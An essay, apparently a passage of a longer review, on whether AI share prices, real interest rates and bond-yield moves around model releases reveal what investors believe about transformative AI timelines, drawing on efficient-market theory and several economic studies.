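Competition is the most familiar reason why progress in AI might not make AI companies more valuable. If several developers sell models that customers see as interchangeable, they will cut prices towards the cost of running the models, and customers will get most of the benefit. A company might therefore build AGI and earn only an ordinary return on it. An unexpectedly good free model could even lower AI share prices while giving people good reason to expect AGI sooner, because it would be evidence both that progress was fast and that nobody could charge much for it.

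The winners may also be companies whose shares the public can't buy. Chen (2026) pointed out in *Hedging the Singularity* that founders and early investors own much of the relevant companies, and that some of these companies may not exist yet.

Governments could take a large part of the gains. If AI put many people out of work, voters might demand heavy taxes on AI profits, and a state that saw AGI as a source of military power might take over the company that built it. In the two-state example, a tax on half of the extra 200 lowers the price from 140 to 120. The price would also fall to 120 if investors instead halved their probability of transformative AI, so new tax proposals could have the same effect on the price as bad news about the technology.

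The last obstacle is that shareholders might not be alive to use the money, or might not need it. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) sets out the standard theory, in which an asset's price depends on what it pays in each possible future and how much investors would value extra money in that future. Andrews and Farboodi noted that a payment is worth nothing to investors after human extinction, and may be worth nothing in a world where everyone already has all they want. News that AGI was closer and more dangerous than people thought could therefore lower the price of AI shares.

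AI share prices can also rise because investors expect to value extra money more in a transformative future. People who fear losing their jobs to AI, for example, have a reason to own AI companies, because the shares would pay most when their wages had disappeared. Suppose investors would value an extra dollar twice as much in the transformative future as in the ordinary one. A 20% probability of that future then affects the share price as much as a 33% probability otherwise would, and the company with a payoff of 300 is worth 167 instead of 140. If investors would instead value an extra dollar only half as much, because they would be so rich in the transformative future, the same 20% has the effect of 11%, and the company is worth 122.

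Chen built a model of this motive for owning AI shares, and AI agents wrote most of the paper from his specification. In the model, a "singularity" raises total consumption by half but cuts the typical household's consumption by a quarter. If the chance of this is 1% a year, AI shares trade at 26.5 times their dividends and other shares at 13.3 times. Adding a 20% chance that the event kills everyone reduces those figures to 20.5 and 12.0. Government payments to displaced households would also lower AI share prices, because people would need the insurance less. The exact numbers depend on assumptions that nobody can check, but the model shows that a small probability can support a large premium when investors fear the outcome.

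### Revenue and growth implied by current prices

Most of the value of today's AI companies may come from ordinary products such as chips, cloud computing, coding assistants and advertising. Several analysts have tried to test this by comparing the companies' market values with the profits these products could plausibly earn.

Two Goldman Sachs analysts, Dominic Wilson and Vickie Chang, estimated the present value of generative AI's extra income for the owners of American capital at $8 trillion, while AI-related companies had gained about $19 trillion in market value (Fortune, 2025). The bank's plausible range for that income was $5 trillion to $19 trillion, which excluded foreign profits, entirely new sources of profit and any breakthrough towards AGI (investingLive, 2025). Seven months later, Goldman Sachs' *Are US stock market valuations outpacing fundamentals?* (2026) put the income at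 about $9 trillion and the market gain since November 2022 at about $27 trillion.

Factors other than AGI may explain some of the remaining $18 trillion, so it shouldn't be read as the market's price for AGI. The companies' profits from foreign sales and other businesses may have grown since 2022. Some of the gain may reflect a lower discount rate, and some may be overpricing. Goldman Sachs found that rising earnings had recently contributed more to the American market's gains than rising valuations.

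Nvidia's price supports the same conclusion. AdvisorAnalyst's *What the Market Is Betting On* (2026) summarises work by Michael Mauboussin and Dan Callahan, who divide a company's value into what it would be worth if its profits stayed at their present level and what investors pay for future growth. The growth part makes up a smaller share of Nvidia's value now than it did on average in the early 2000s, because profits have risen so much. But those profits partly depend on hopes for advanced AI, since Nvidia earns them from companies that are building data centres for future demand. If these companies lost confidence, Nvidia's present profits would fall as well.

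In *AI's $1.5T Question*, the investor David Cahn (2026) worked out how much customers must eventually spend to justify that building. He started from Nvidia's projected annual rate of data-centre revenue, which his total implies is about $375 billion. He doubled it to cover buildings, power and other equipment, then doubled it again to leave the cloud company and the AI developer a combined margin of 50%. Customers must therefore spend $1.5 trillion over the lifetime of one year's investment. If the equipment lasts four years and companies keep investing at the same rate, customers must spend $1.5 trillion every year. A 25% margin would lower the requirement to $1 trillion.

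*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses capital expenditure to estimate what managers believe about AI. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $155 billion in 2022. Wachter and Wachter assume that this spending only replaced worn-out equipment, and that a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, which implies a stock of $620 billion. The same companies' actual and projected spending for 2024 to 2027 totals $2,452 billion. In the model, the amount of capital a company wants is proportional to the capital's productivity. After allowing for replacement, the spending makes sense only if AI capital has become about 2.7 times as productive.

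The calculation works without knowing the level of the discount rate, which cancels out, but it assumes that the rate did not change. The estimate measures what managers believe, and they could be wrong. Wachter and Wachter compared this danger to the fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s, when companies built far more capacity than customers wanted. They also noted that if the winner takes most of the market, each company may invest as if it will win, making total investment too high even if everyone is right about the technology. Cautious managers, on the other hand, may be investing too little. Caballero argued in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (2026) that an overoptimistic valuation can leave the economy permanently larger if companies build enough before the valuation falls.

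A productivity gain of 2.7 times in the AI sector is large, but it isn't transformative AI. If no further jump follows, Wachter and Wachter estimate that it would add about 5 percentage points to American GDP by 2030. The AI sector would produce about $2 trillion a year, or 8% of output, according to their slides. Present investment could therefore pay off completely without transformative AI, and a crash caused by doubts about that payoff need not involve doubts about AGI.

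The headline estimate of up to 58 points of extra growth by 2030 requires two more jumps of the same size. Wachter and Wachter gave each jump a 50% chance because that value represents the greatest uncertainty. They did not derive it from the spending or from share prices.

They did use share prices for the years after 2030. The S&P 500's dividend yield was 1.06% in May 2026, and they put the required return, after inflation, at about 8%. The constant-growth formula then implies that dividends will grow by about 7% a year. They set this equal to the AI sector's expected growth, which gave about a 4% chance each year of another jump. This is a bold assumption, since most companies in the index don't make AI. The dividend yield also leaves out share buybacks, and including them would lower the implied growth rate.

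Even if one accepts the method, a crash would change its result very little. Suppose the whole S&P 500 halved while dividends and the required return stayed the same. The yield would double to 2.12%, implied growth would fall to about 5.9%, and the yearly probability of another jump would fall from 4.1% to 3.5%. If the index halved because investors raised their required return by about one percentage point instead, the probability would not change.

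## How well do markets gather information about a technology?

A forecaster can learn something about AI from a crash only if some investors have learned something about AI and traded on it. Financial economists have argued for more than half a century about how well this process works.

### The efficient market hypothesis

In 1970 the economist Eugene Fama called a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" available information. Cochrane (2013) described how competition produces this result. When traders receive a signal that a company will be worth more in future, they try to buy its shares, and they bid the price up until it includes the news. In symbols:

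price today = E[price next year + payout | information] / (1 + r)

Here E means the expected value given the information, and r is again the discount rate. The information includes only past prices in the weak form of the hypothesis, everything public in the semi-strong form, and private knowledge as well in the strong form. If only the semi-strong form holds, a crash in AI share prices shows how investors have weighed public facts. If the strong form holds, a crash could also reveal what a laboratory has kept secret.

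An efficient price can still turn out to be badly wrong. If all the available evidence supports a 20% chance that a new product will succeed, an efficient price reflects that chance and will look far too low if the product succeeds. The efficient-market hypothesis implies only that nobody could have used the available information to predict which way the price would be wrong.

Nobody can test the hypothesis without also assuming something about r. Institutional Investor's *The Great Divide over Market Efficiency* gives the example of a standard model in which a share's expected return depends only on how strongly it moves with the whole market. Actual returns do not fit this model, perhaps because investors misuse information or perhaps because the model is wrong about the returns they want. In Walker's interview *Eugene Fama — For Whom is the Market Efficient?*, Fama calls this the joint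 hypothesis problem. If AI shares halved and then recovered, one economist could call the fall a panic and another could say that investors had briefly demanded a higher return.

The problem matters much less over a few hours or days, because investors demand only a tiny return over so short a time. The most persuasive evidence for market efficiency therefore comes from sudden events whose causes became known later.

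### Evidence that prices contain hidden information

The space shuttle Challenger exploded at 11:39 a.m. on 28 January 1986. Rockwell made the shuttle and its main engines, Martin Marietta made the external fuel tank, Morton Thiokol made the booster rockets, and Lockheed managed ground support. Maloney and Mulherin (2003), in *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market*, followed trading in all four companies' shares that day. The news reached the Dow Jones wire at 11:47. By 11:52, so many people were trying to sell Morton Thiokol shares that the New York Stock Exchange suspended trading in them. They ended the day down 11.86%, while the other three companies' shares fell between 2% and 3.3%. A presidential commission took until June to conclude that the seals in Morton Thiokol's boosters had failed in the cold.

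Morton Thiokol depended more on NASA than the others did, but Maloney and Mulherin calculated that a delay to the shuttle programme would have justified a fall of only about 4.5% in its share price. The company's market value fell by about $200 million, close to their estimate of what the disaster eventually cost it. However, $150 million of that estimate is profit they assumed the company would have made on a contract it decided not to bid for, which makes the match less impressive.

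Morton Thiokol's shares also took longer to stand out from the others than the trading halt suggests. When they first traded again, at 12:36, they were down 6%, but Martin Marietta's were down 8%. Almost an hour after the explosion, someone who looked only at prices would have blamed the wrong company. That changed in the afternoon, as Morton Thiokol's shares kept falling and the others recovered.

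Some people already knew about the fault in the seals, including Morton Thiokol's engineers, who had advised against launching that morning because of it. Maloney and Mulherin found no record of trading by the company's insiders that day, although junior staff did not have to report their trades. Even if every sale before the halt came from someone who knew, those sellers avoided only about $114,000 in losses. It is still unknown how the knowledge reached the share price.

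Armen Alchian, an economist at the defence research institute RAND, wanted to know which metal fuelled the new hydrogen bomb, but this was a military secret and his colleagues would not tell him. He looked up the producers of lithium, beryllium, thorium and other candidates in a government yearbook and compared their share prices. Only shares in the Lithium Corporation of America had risen sharply. He circulated a memorandum that correctly named lithium, and RAND made him withdraw it. The study was lost, but *The stock market speaks* (Newhard, 2014) reconstructs it.

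Alchian remembered the shares rising from $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December, before the successful test. But according to the prices Newhard collected, the shares stood at $5.125 at the end of 1953 and $8.875 on the last trading day before the test of 1 March 1954. They didn't pass $13 until 23 March, nine days after the New York Times reported a record hydrogen explosion. Much of the rise that Alchian remembered as a prediction was therefore a reaction to the test.

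Lithium's role was not entirely secret either. *Popular Science* had suggested it as a bomb material in 1952, and the *Wall Street Journal* called it the key to a new hydrogen bomb in January 1954. Demand for lithium in greases and ceramics was also growing. Still, Lithium Corporation's shares rose 461% in 1954, compared with 61% to 64% for the three other metal producers in Newhard's comparison. *Explosive returns* (Struby, 2024) supported Alchian's finding with more rigorous tests, although the results depended somewhat on the period used to measure normal returns. The case is good evidence that investors can combine scattered clues, but weaker evidence that they discovered a secret.

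People remember anecdotes like these because the market turned out to be right. Orange juice is a fairer test, because the weather gives traders a new result every day. Roll (1984), in *Orange Juice and Weather*, chose frozen concentrate because more than 98% of American production came from the area around Orlando, Florida. Weather in one place therefore had a large effect on supply, and orange juice prices could not affect the weather. Traders buy and sell futures, which are contracts that fix a price now for juice to be delivered later, and futures prices rise when a frost threatens the crop.

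Roll found that changes in the price of orange juice futures helped to predict errors in the official temperature forecast. Vaughan Williams explains in *Can orange juice help forecast the weather?* that when the price closed above its opening level, there was reason to expect colder weather than the National Weather Service had forecast. Roll told a newspaper that the traders employed their own meteorologists and had a bigger incentive than the Weather Service to be right.

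However, temperature surprises explained only 1% to 4% of the variation in futures returns, and critics of efficient markets often cited this result. Boudoukh, Richardson and colleagues (2003), in *Do Asset Prices Reflect Fundamentals?*, replied that a drop from 80 to 50 degrees Fahrenheit does nothing to an orange crop, while a drop from 30 to 25 can ruin it. When they looked only at temperatures near or below freezing, temperature explained about half the variation in returns. Freezing days made up 4.5% of the winter but accounted for two thirds of its price variation.

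Similarly, most daily movements in AI shares may have no visible connection with AI progress, even if investors respond well to the rare news that matters. But orange traders know that 32 degrees is the important threshold, and they find out the next morning whether they were right. Investors have no agreed threshold for AGI and have never seen it arrive.

### Why prices leave information out

Traders will pay for research only if they can profit from it. In Grossman and Stiglitz's *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, published in 1980, this leads to a proof that prices cannot reflect all costly information. The payoff from a share has two parts:

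u = θ + ε

A trader can learn θ by paying a research cost, c, but nobody can learn ε in advance. Traders who do not pay can infer θ only roughly from the price, because random changes in the supply of shares also move the price. If the price revealed θ completely, nobody would pay to learn it. But then the price would contain no information about θ, and research would become profitable again. The market can therefore reach equilibrium only if prices leave out enough information to reward the people who collect it.

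The model also gives the amount left out:

1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n

Here ρ² is the squared correlation between the price and θ, so it would be 1 if the price revealed everything that research can discover. The letter a measures how strongly traders dislike risk, and n is the variance of θ divided by the variance of ε. A high n means research can discover most of what affects the payoff.

Suppose, for illustration, that a × c is 0.05. If research can explain half the variation in the payoff, n is 1 and ρ² is 0.89. If it can explain only a sixth, n is 0.2 and ρ² falls to 0.47. If it can explain less than about a tenth, nobody pays for the research and the price reflects none of what it would have found. Next year's chip sales probably resemble the first case. The date of AGI, on which well-informed experts disagree by decades, may be closer to the last.

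In this model, more uninformed trading hides more of what the researchers know, but it also makes their knowledge more profitable, so more traders pay for research. Grossman and Stiglitz showed that the two effects cancel exactly, leaving prices as informative as before. A mania among amateur investors therefore doesn't have to make AI share prices less informative, provided that enough professionals have the money and patience to trade against them.

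In practice, prices seem to move too much. In 1981 the economist Robert Shiller compared American share prices since 1871 with what the shares would have been worth to someone who knew all the later dividends and discounted them at a constant rate. If the price is the best forecast of that value, then:

value = price + forecast error

If a share price is the best forecast of the value of future dividends, the forecast error must be unrelated to the price, or investors could have used the price to improve their forecast. The value of the dividends should therefore vary more than the price. Shiller found that it varied less, and that prices were five to thirteen times too volatile for news about dividends to explain.

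Allan Kleidon, and separately Terry Marsh and Robert Merton, replied in 1986 that Shiller had assumed dividends would return to a steady growth trend. If bad news lowers dividends permanently, a large fall in the price is reasonable. Managers also smooth dividends from year to year, which makes companies' prospects look steadier than they are. Other economists attributed much of the remaining volatility to changes in the discount rate. Investors may therefore have been rational, but price movements of this kind give an AI forecaster little information about the technology.

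In 1989, David Cutler, James Poterba and Lawrence Summers found it difficult to attribute more than a third of the variation in the American market's returns to economic news. They also listed the fifty largest one-day movements since the Second World War, with the explanations the New York Times gave the next day. On many of those days they could find no news important enough to justify the change. News may still have caused some of these movements, since newspapers can miss the reason for a trade, and the orange juice research shows how easily a statistical test can miss a real connection. But AI shares could fall sharply without investors having learned anything important.

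In 2021, Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen proposed one explanation for such movements. Many funds must keep a roughly fixed fraction of their money in equities, so few investors are ready to buy when others want to sell. Gabaix and Koijen used unusual purchases and sales by large groups of investors to estimate that each dollar moved into the stock market raises its total value by about five dollars. At that rate, $200 billion of net selling could remove $1 trillion of market value even if none of the sellers had learned anything about AI. The effect per dollar should be smaller for AI shares alone, because investors can replace one company's shares with another's more easily than they can replace the whole market.

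Falls of this kind are another reason to keep the likelihood ratio for an unexplained crash fairly close to 1.

### What investors and laboratories know about AI

Investors know a good deal about AI as a business. Analysts ask suppliers about chip orders, lenders read a data centre's contracts before financing it, and investors in private funding rounds see developers' unpublished accounts. A careful outsider may learn the same facts months later, or never. A crash in AI shares can therefore be an early sign that customers are cancelling orders or spending less than they promised.

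The people who know most about the technology work in the laboratories. They have used the unreleased models, and they know which training runs failed and which research ideas look promising. In the Future of Life Institute's *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, Halperin, an economist who once worked at a hedge fund, discussed how this knowledge might reach prices. He said that if ten people developed AGI in a basement and told nobody, prices would not move until they released it. He thought it more likely that progress would be gradual, with plenty of public information and some leaks. As a precedent, he cited research showing that shares of companies that stood to gain from coups organised by the CIA rose before the coups took place.

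Nobody can build an enormous data centre in secret, so investors will notice if a developer is preparing a much larger training run. They are less likely to notice a new algorithm, or an AI system that has begun to speed up its developer's own research. An employee who knows about either may be unable to trade on it. Newhard noted that American courts had not yet restricted insider trading when Lithium Corporation's shares rose in 1954. Today the law forbids much of it, and an employee of a private developer cannot sell its shares on an exchange.

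After investors learn a technical fact, someone still has to work out what it implies for AGI and trade on the conclusion. Halperin told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that banks' and consultancies' ten-year growth forecasts had hardly changed on average, although some individual forecasters had become much more optimistic. However, the price depends on the marginal trader rather than on average opinion. This trader is indifferent between buying and selling, and may have studied the subject far more closely than most. But well-informed traders can correct a price only if they have enough capital.

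Traders also need to be able to wait. Halperin gave the example of election betting, where hopeless candidates can have good odds four years before a vote. A trader who bets against them will almost certainly win, but has to tie up money for years to make a small profit. A fund manager with a view about AGI in 2040 is worse off, because clients may withdraw their money after two bad years. Halperin therefore found market evidence most useful against very short timelines. By the same reasoning, a crash should be stronger evidence against AGI in 2028 than against AGI in 2040.

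Investors can misjudge unfamiliar events even when the evidence is public and the wait is short. China locked down Wuhan on 23 January 2020, but American share prices reached a record high on 19 February, before the pandemic crash. Experts had warned of such a pandemic for decades, and investors could study earlier outbreaks, whereas they have no earlier case of AGI to study.

Investors may therefore be very good at forecasting next year's AI sales and still know little about when AGI will arrive. Suppose, as an invented example, that weak AI revenue next year has a probability of 0.40 if AGI will arrive by 2030 and 0.60 if it will not, and that investors know nothing else that bears on AGI. If AI shares crashed before every year of weak revenue and no strong ones, a crash would lower a 40% forecast of AGI by 2030 to 31%. Real investors also make mistakes about revenue. If shares crashed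 before 70% of weak years and 30% of strong ones, a crash would lower the forecast only to 36%.

### Why the market's critics are not all rich

A person can distrust a market price without knowing which way it is wrong. Someone who thinks investors have barely considered AGI, for example, may have no idea whether AI shares are too cheap or too expensive. Defenders of market prices often say that anyone who knows better than the market should be rich, but this assumes that doubters know whether the price is too high or too low.

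An investor who knows which way a share price will eventually move can still lose money. Suppose an investor correctly believes that an AI company's shares will double within five years, and buys $200 worth with $100 of savings and a $100 loan. If the shares halve first, they are worth only as much as the loan. The lender will demand its money back, and the investor will have nothing left when the shares recover. Without the loan, the investor could have waited for the recovery, but the potential profit would have been much smaller.

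Waiting is also harder than it sounds. Halperin told the Future of Life Institute that as a teenager he put a few hundred dollars into the chipmaker TSMC shortly before the 2008 financial crisis. His father advised him to hold on, but Halperin sold in the week the market reached its lowest point and missed the company's enormous later rise.

Some people who disagreed with the market about AI have made a lot of money. Leopold Aschenbrenner founded the hedge fund Situational Awareness to invest on the expectation of rapid AI progress. By the time of Halperin's interview, it had about $1.5 billion and had reported a return of 47%. This is some evidence that prices had been too low, but investors who made equally bold bets and lost are less likely to make the news. Halperin did not find such profits strange, because someone who spends all day studying AI should earn a reward for bringing that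 knowledge to the market, much as Grossman and Stiglitz argued.

The reply is stronger against a critic who is certain that AI shares are badly mispriced and that the correction will come soon. Such a critic would expect to profit soon, and should be able to explain why professional investors with far more money have not already taken the opportunity.

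## Do interest rates reveal beliefs about AGI better than AI shares do?

A share in an AI company gains value only if that company profits from AI. A government bond pays the same amounts whoever builds AGI, so its price mainly reflects how much investors value future money compared with money today. If they expect AI to change the whole economy, that valuation should change and move bond prices.

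A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price and keeps it until the last payment, so the yield rises when the price falls. Payments on inflation-linked bonds rise with consumer prices, so their yields measure the real interest rate directly. In a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that the prospect of AGI would push up long-term real interest rates, and that the low rates of the time showed investors did not expect it soon.

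### Why AGI could raise real interest rates

People who expect to be far richer in 2040 have little reason to save for 2040, and may prefer to borrow and spend some of that wealth now. People who expect everyone to be dead by 2040 have no reason to save for it at all. In both cases fewer people want to lend and more want to borrow, so the interest rate rises. In symbols:

r = ρ + δ + g / σ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is time preference (how much people prefer spending now simply because it is sooner), δ is the yearly risk of extinction, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to shift consumption over time. If σ is low, people dislike being poor now and rich later, so growth raises the interest rate a lot.

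If ρ is 1%, σ is 1 and there is no risk of extinction, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) define transformative AI that goes well as 30% growth. Real rates in the data behind their forum post never went above 5%.

Investors cannot be certain when transformative AI will arrive, so the post also used a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which gives a 2% chance of arrival each year until 2030, 3% until 2036 and 4% after that. Chow and colleagues assumed a 15% chance that transformative AI would kill everyone and an 85% chance that it would raise growth from 1.8% to 30%. The resulting 30-year real rate was 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if transformative AI were impossible.

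The increase is only about 3 percentage points because a bond payment is worth almost nothing to someone who is dead or extremely rich. Buyers therefore need compensation mainly for the chance that transformative AI arrives before the bond pays, which averages a little over 3% a year in Cotra's forecast. For the same reason, whether AI turns out well has little effect on interest rates. Raising the chance of extinction from 0% to 100% lifts the 30-year rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

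The date matters much more, as the results for other timelines show.

| Chance of transformative AI | Increase in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra) | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 points |

The actual 30-year real rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022. That is lower than the model predicts even without AI, a common fault of such simple models, so its predicted increases are more informative than its predicted levels. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or investors were making an enormous mistake. The table supports a narrower conclusion. Rates would have been unmistakably higher if investors had thought there was a 50% chance of transformative AI within ten years, but a 10% chance by 2043 would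 add only half a point, too little to distinguish from everything else that affects interest rates.

Three years later, in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin discussed why interest rates still did not reflect Silicon Valley's expectations of growth.

### Past growth, past deaths and real rates

The forum post compared real rates on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with economic growth over the next 10 to 20 years. High rates usually came before fast growth. But few of the observations are independent, because the periods overlap and the four economies tend to grow together. Interest rates and growth also both fell over these decades, which could produce the pattern even if neither affected the other.

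Chow and colleagues used better evidence in the later paper. They added surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries, and subtracted the forecasters' expected inflation from the yields on ordinary bonds to get real rates. They found that real rates tended to rise when forecasters raised their expectations of growth, and that rates were also higher after bursts of valuable patents, which should raise expected growth for reasons unrelated to the bond market. Andrews and Farboodi report that the relationship is still positive in the June 2026 version, unlike in several earlier studies that used short-term rates or cruder measures of expected inflation. The distinction between short and long periods matters because a central bank that raises rates to fight inflation slows growth for a year or two.

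This is reasonable evidence that growth expectations affect real rates when growth varies by a few percentage points, but it cannot show what would happen at 30% growth.

Nobody has measured how interest rates respond to the risk of extinction, so Chow and colleagues turned to studies of individuals. When a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less in a future they may not see. But people who expect a disaster to ruin them without killing them save more to prepare for it.

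### Why the same theory gives no clear answer for shares

Faster growth raises company profits, but it also raises the rate at which investors discount them. Take an ordinary company whose payouts grow as fast as the economy, and leave out the risk of extinction. Putting the formula for r into the constant-growth formula for share prices gives:

price / next year's payout = 1 / (ρ + g / σ − g)

Suppose ρ is 3% and investors raise their growth forecast from 2% to 4%. If σ is 2, the share price rises from 50 to 100 times the payout. If σ is 1, it stays at 33 times. If σ is 0.5, it falls from 20 times to 14. The real interest rate rises in all three cases.

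AI companies would presumably grow faster than the economy, so their shares have a better chance of rising. But a forecaster would need to know σ, and how much of the gains the companies would capture, to interpret a change in their share prices. If the theory is right, real rates are a better indicator because investors' expectations of AGI can push them in only one direction.

### Can anyone profit from betting on AGI with bonds?

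If investors are overlooking AGI, someone who expects it should be able to profit by betting that rates will rise. The usual way is to borrow long-term bonds, sell them, and buy them back after their price falls. In an example from Chow and colleagues, a fund of long-term inflation-linked bonds would lose about 60% of its value if real rates rose by 3 percentage points. They estimated that such a rise would be worth roughly $1 trillion to people who bet against US government bonds.

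Critics of the argument reply that nobody could enjoy the winnings. An asset that pays $100 the day after transformative AI arrives is worth almost nothing to an owner who will by then be dead or immensely rich. Nobody should buy it on the last day before AI arrives, so nobody should buy it the day before that in the hope of reselling it, and so on back to the present. A bet on rising rates therefore pays only if many other people come to expect transformative AI while money is still useful.

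A few well-informed investors also could not raise interest rates by spending their own savings, because the world's savings are too large. Tens of millions of people would have to save less. On this view, interest rates reflect what well-off savers in general believe more than what the best-informed traders believe.

Chow and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argued that rates would probably rise before AGI arrived, unless an AI killed everyone before investors noticed anything. They also pointed out that borrowing makes sense even if rates never rise. If someone thinks there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year and borrows $10 at no interest, their expected repayment is only $5. Borrowing is worthwhile for them at any interest rate below 100%.

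The borrowing argument gives believers a reason to act, but it does not show that they could move the market, because banks limit how much anyone can borrow. Whether rates would rise in time depends on how gradually AGI arrives. If the signs build up over several years, ordinary savers will notice them and early bettors can take profits. If the first clear signs come only months before AGI, real rates could stay low almost until it arrives. Low rates are therefore better evidence against a gradual, visible transformation than against a sudden one.

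One reader of the post doubted that traders had any probability of transformative AI in mind. If they had none, the release of a new AI model should not affect government bonds.

### Yields around the release of AI models

Andrews and Farboodi examined American bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. On average, yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks after the release. Most of the fall came in the two or three weeks before the release, perhaps because outside testers already had access to some of the models.

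Many other things moved bond prices in those years, so Andrews and Farboodi estimated how often such falls would occur by chance. They drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number of dates in each year as in the real list, and repeated the calculation for each set. In a second test, they kept the real dates but shifted the series of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. The table gives the resulting p-values, corrected for testing many bonds at once. Each p-value is the probability of a change at least as large as the one observed if releases had no effect.

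| Period around each release | Random dates | Shifted yields |
|---|---|---|
| 15 trading days on each side | 3.9% | 8.0% |
| 30 trading days on each side | 13.2% | 15.0% |

The evidence is fairly good over the shorter period and weak over the longer one. It becomes stronger when Andrews and Farboodi separate the releases by what they implied about AI progress, using forecasts from Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier at the time of 17 releases and later at the time of 13. Yields fell mainly around the first group, where the random-date test gave 0.7% for the shorter period and 4.0% for the longer. Yields did not change significantly around the other 13.

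These results do not depend on any single release, although Andrews and Farboodi found that they lose statistical significance when certain combinations of two or three are left out. Nvidia's shares and the S&P 500 moved little more around the releases than on random dates. In this respect bonds were the better indicator, because they responded to AI news when the most prominent AI share did not.

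But yields fell, whereas the theory predicted that they would rise. Real rates for the distant future fell by about 0.098 points per release. Andrews and Farboodi interpreted the falls using a model that corresponds to the formula for r with σ equal to 0.5. In that model, investors would have reacted this way if they had lowered either their growth forecast by 0.049 points or δ, the yearly probability of extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to a fall of 1.47 points in forecast growth or 2.93 points in δ.

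Taken literally, the estimates imply that three years of rapid AI progress made investors much more pessimistic about growth, or much less inclined to expect an extreme outcome. A change in δ, the probability investors assign to an extreme outcome, cannot be the whole explanation, because such an outcome would make both ordinary and inflation-linked bonds worthless, yet their prices moved by different amounts. Andrews and Farboodi called the estimates surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible.

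Andrews and Farboodi have changed their conclusions since *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), the first version of their paper. Their blog post about the September 2025 version answered the question in its title, "Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?", with "No". By July 2026 they had concluded that investors do take the possibility seriously, because AI news moves the prices of assets not directly connected with AI. That conclusion requires only that yields respond to AI news, so it does not show what investors now believe about growth or extinction.

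### The opposite result for open models

Almost all the models in the original study were closed, meaning that only the developer has a copy. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) added open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, for a sample of 24 closed and 23 open releases. Within 15 trading days, 30-year yields had fallen by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points after closed releases and risen by 0.11 to 0.15 points after open ones. Across all releases, the average effect was close to zero.

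Open and closed models use similar technology, and Metaculus forecasts of AGI moved in much the same way around releases of both, so it is hard to argue that yields simply follow investors' expectations about when AGI will arrive. Björkegren suggested that open models let many more firms build their own AI products, so more firms want to borrow. Investors might also expect open models to spread the gains more widely. The difference could also be partly luck, since the sample is small and the rise in yields after open releases was less certain than the fall after closed ones.

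He also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that moved it later, which conflicts with the July 2026 results. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were open, yields still fell mostly around releases that moved the forecast earlier, but the statistical evidence was weaker.

### Why good news about AI might lower yields

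The direction of the effect depends on how much bond buyers would value extra money after AI transforms the economy. Suppose this has probability p in the next year, and that an extra dollar would then be worth m times as much to them as it would otherwise. The effect on the one-year real rate is roughly:

change in r = p × (1 − m)

An extra dollar would be worth nothing after extinction or in a world of unlimited abundance, so a 1% chance of either adds 1 percentage point to the interest rate, as Chow and colleagues argued. But people would value extra money more if AI left them poorer. On Chen's assumptions, an extra dollar would be worth about 3.2 times as much to the typical household after a singularity that humanity survived as it is now. A 1% chance of this lowers the rate by about 2.2 points, because people want safe savings to fall back on. Investors who thought extinction twice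 as likely as impoverishment would still accept a slightly lower rate than if they expected neither.

Maresca developed this idea in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In his model, AGI raises growth from 2% to 11%, yet the risk-free interest rate falls almost to zero. The extra return investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to more than 20%. In Andrews and Farboodi's explanation, AI moves wealth towards people who own risky assets. The people who set the price of safe bonds do not share in those gains and may lose income from work, so they expect to be poorer even as the economy grows.

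Chow and colleagues had considered inequality but thought its effect was limited. They argued that asset prices mostly reflect what wealthy people want, so if a small elite expected to become enormously rich, its members' wish to spend early would still push rates up. They also doubted that the economy could grow by 30% a year without benefiting almost everyone. The disagreement is largely about who buys government bonds. Rates should rise if the future winners trade bonds freely, but could fall if they put their money into shares and leave bonds to everyone else.

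Ownership can also push rates the other way. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that each household's share of AI labour will depend on its wealth when the technology arrives. In the model, households compete to accumulate wealth, which raises one-year interest rates to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without the competition. Maresca has therefore published models with opposite predictions, which differ in how AI changes the distribution of wealth.

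Caballero's explanation is a savings glut. In his model of the AI boom, most of the capital gains go to rich households, which save a larger share of their wealth than others do. Their extra savings push interest rates down, and low rates help keep AI valuations high. Unlike Maresca's 2026 model, his does not require bond buyers to expect hard times.

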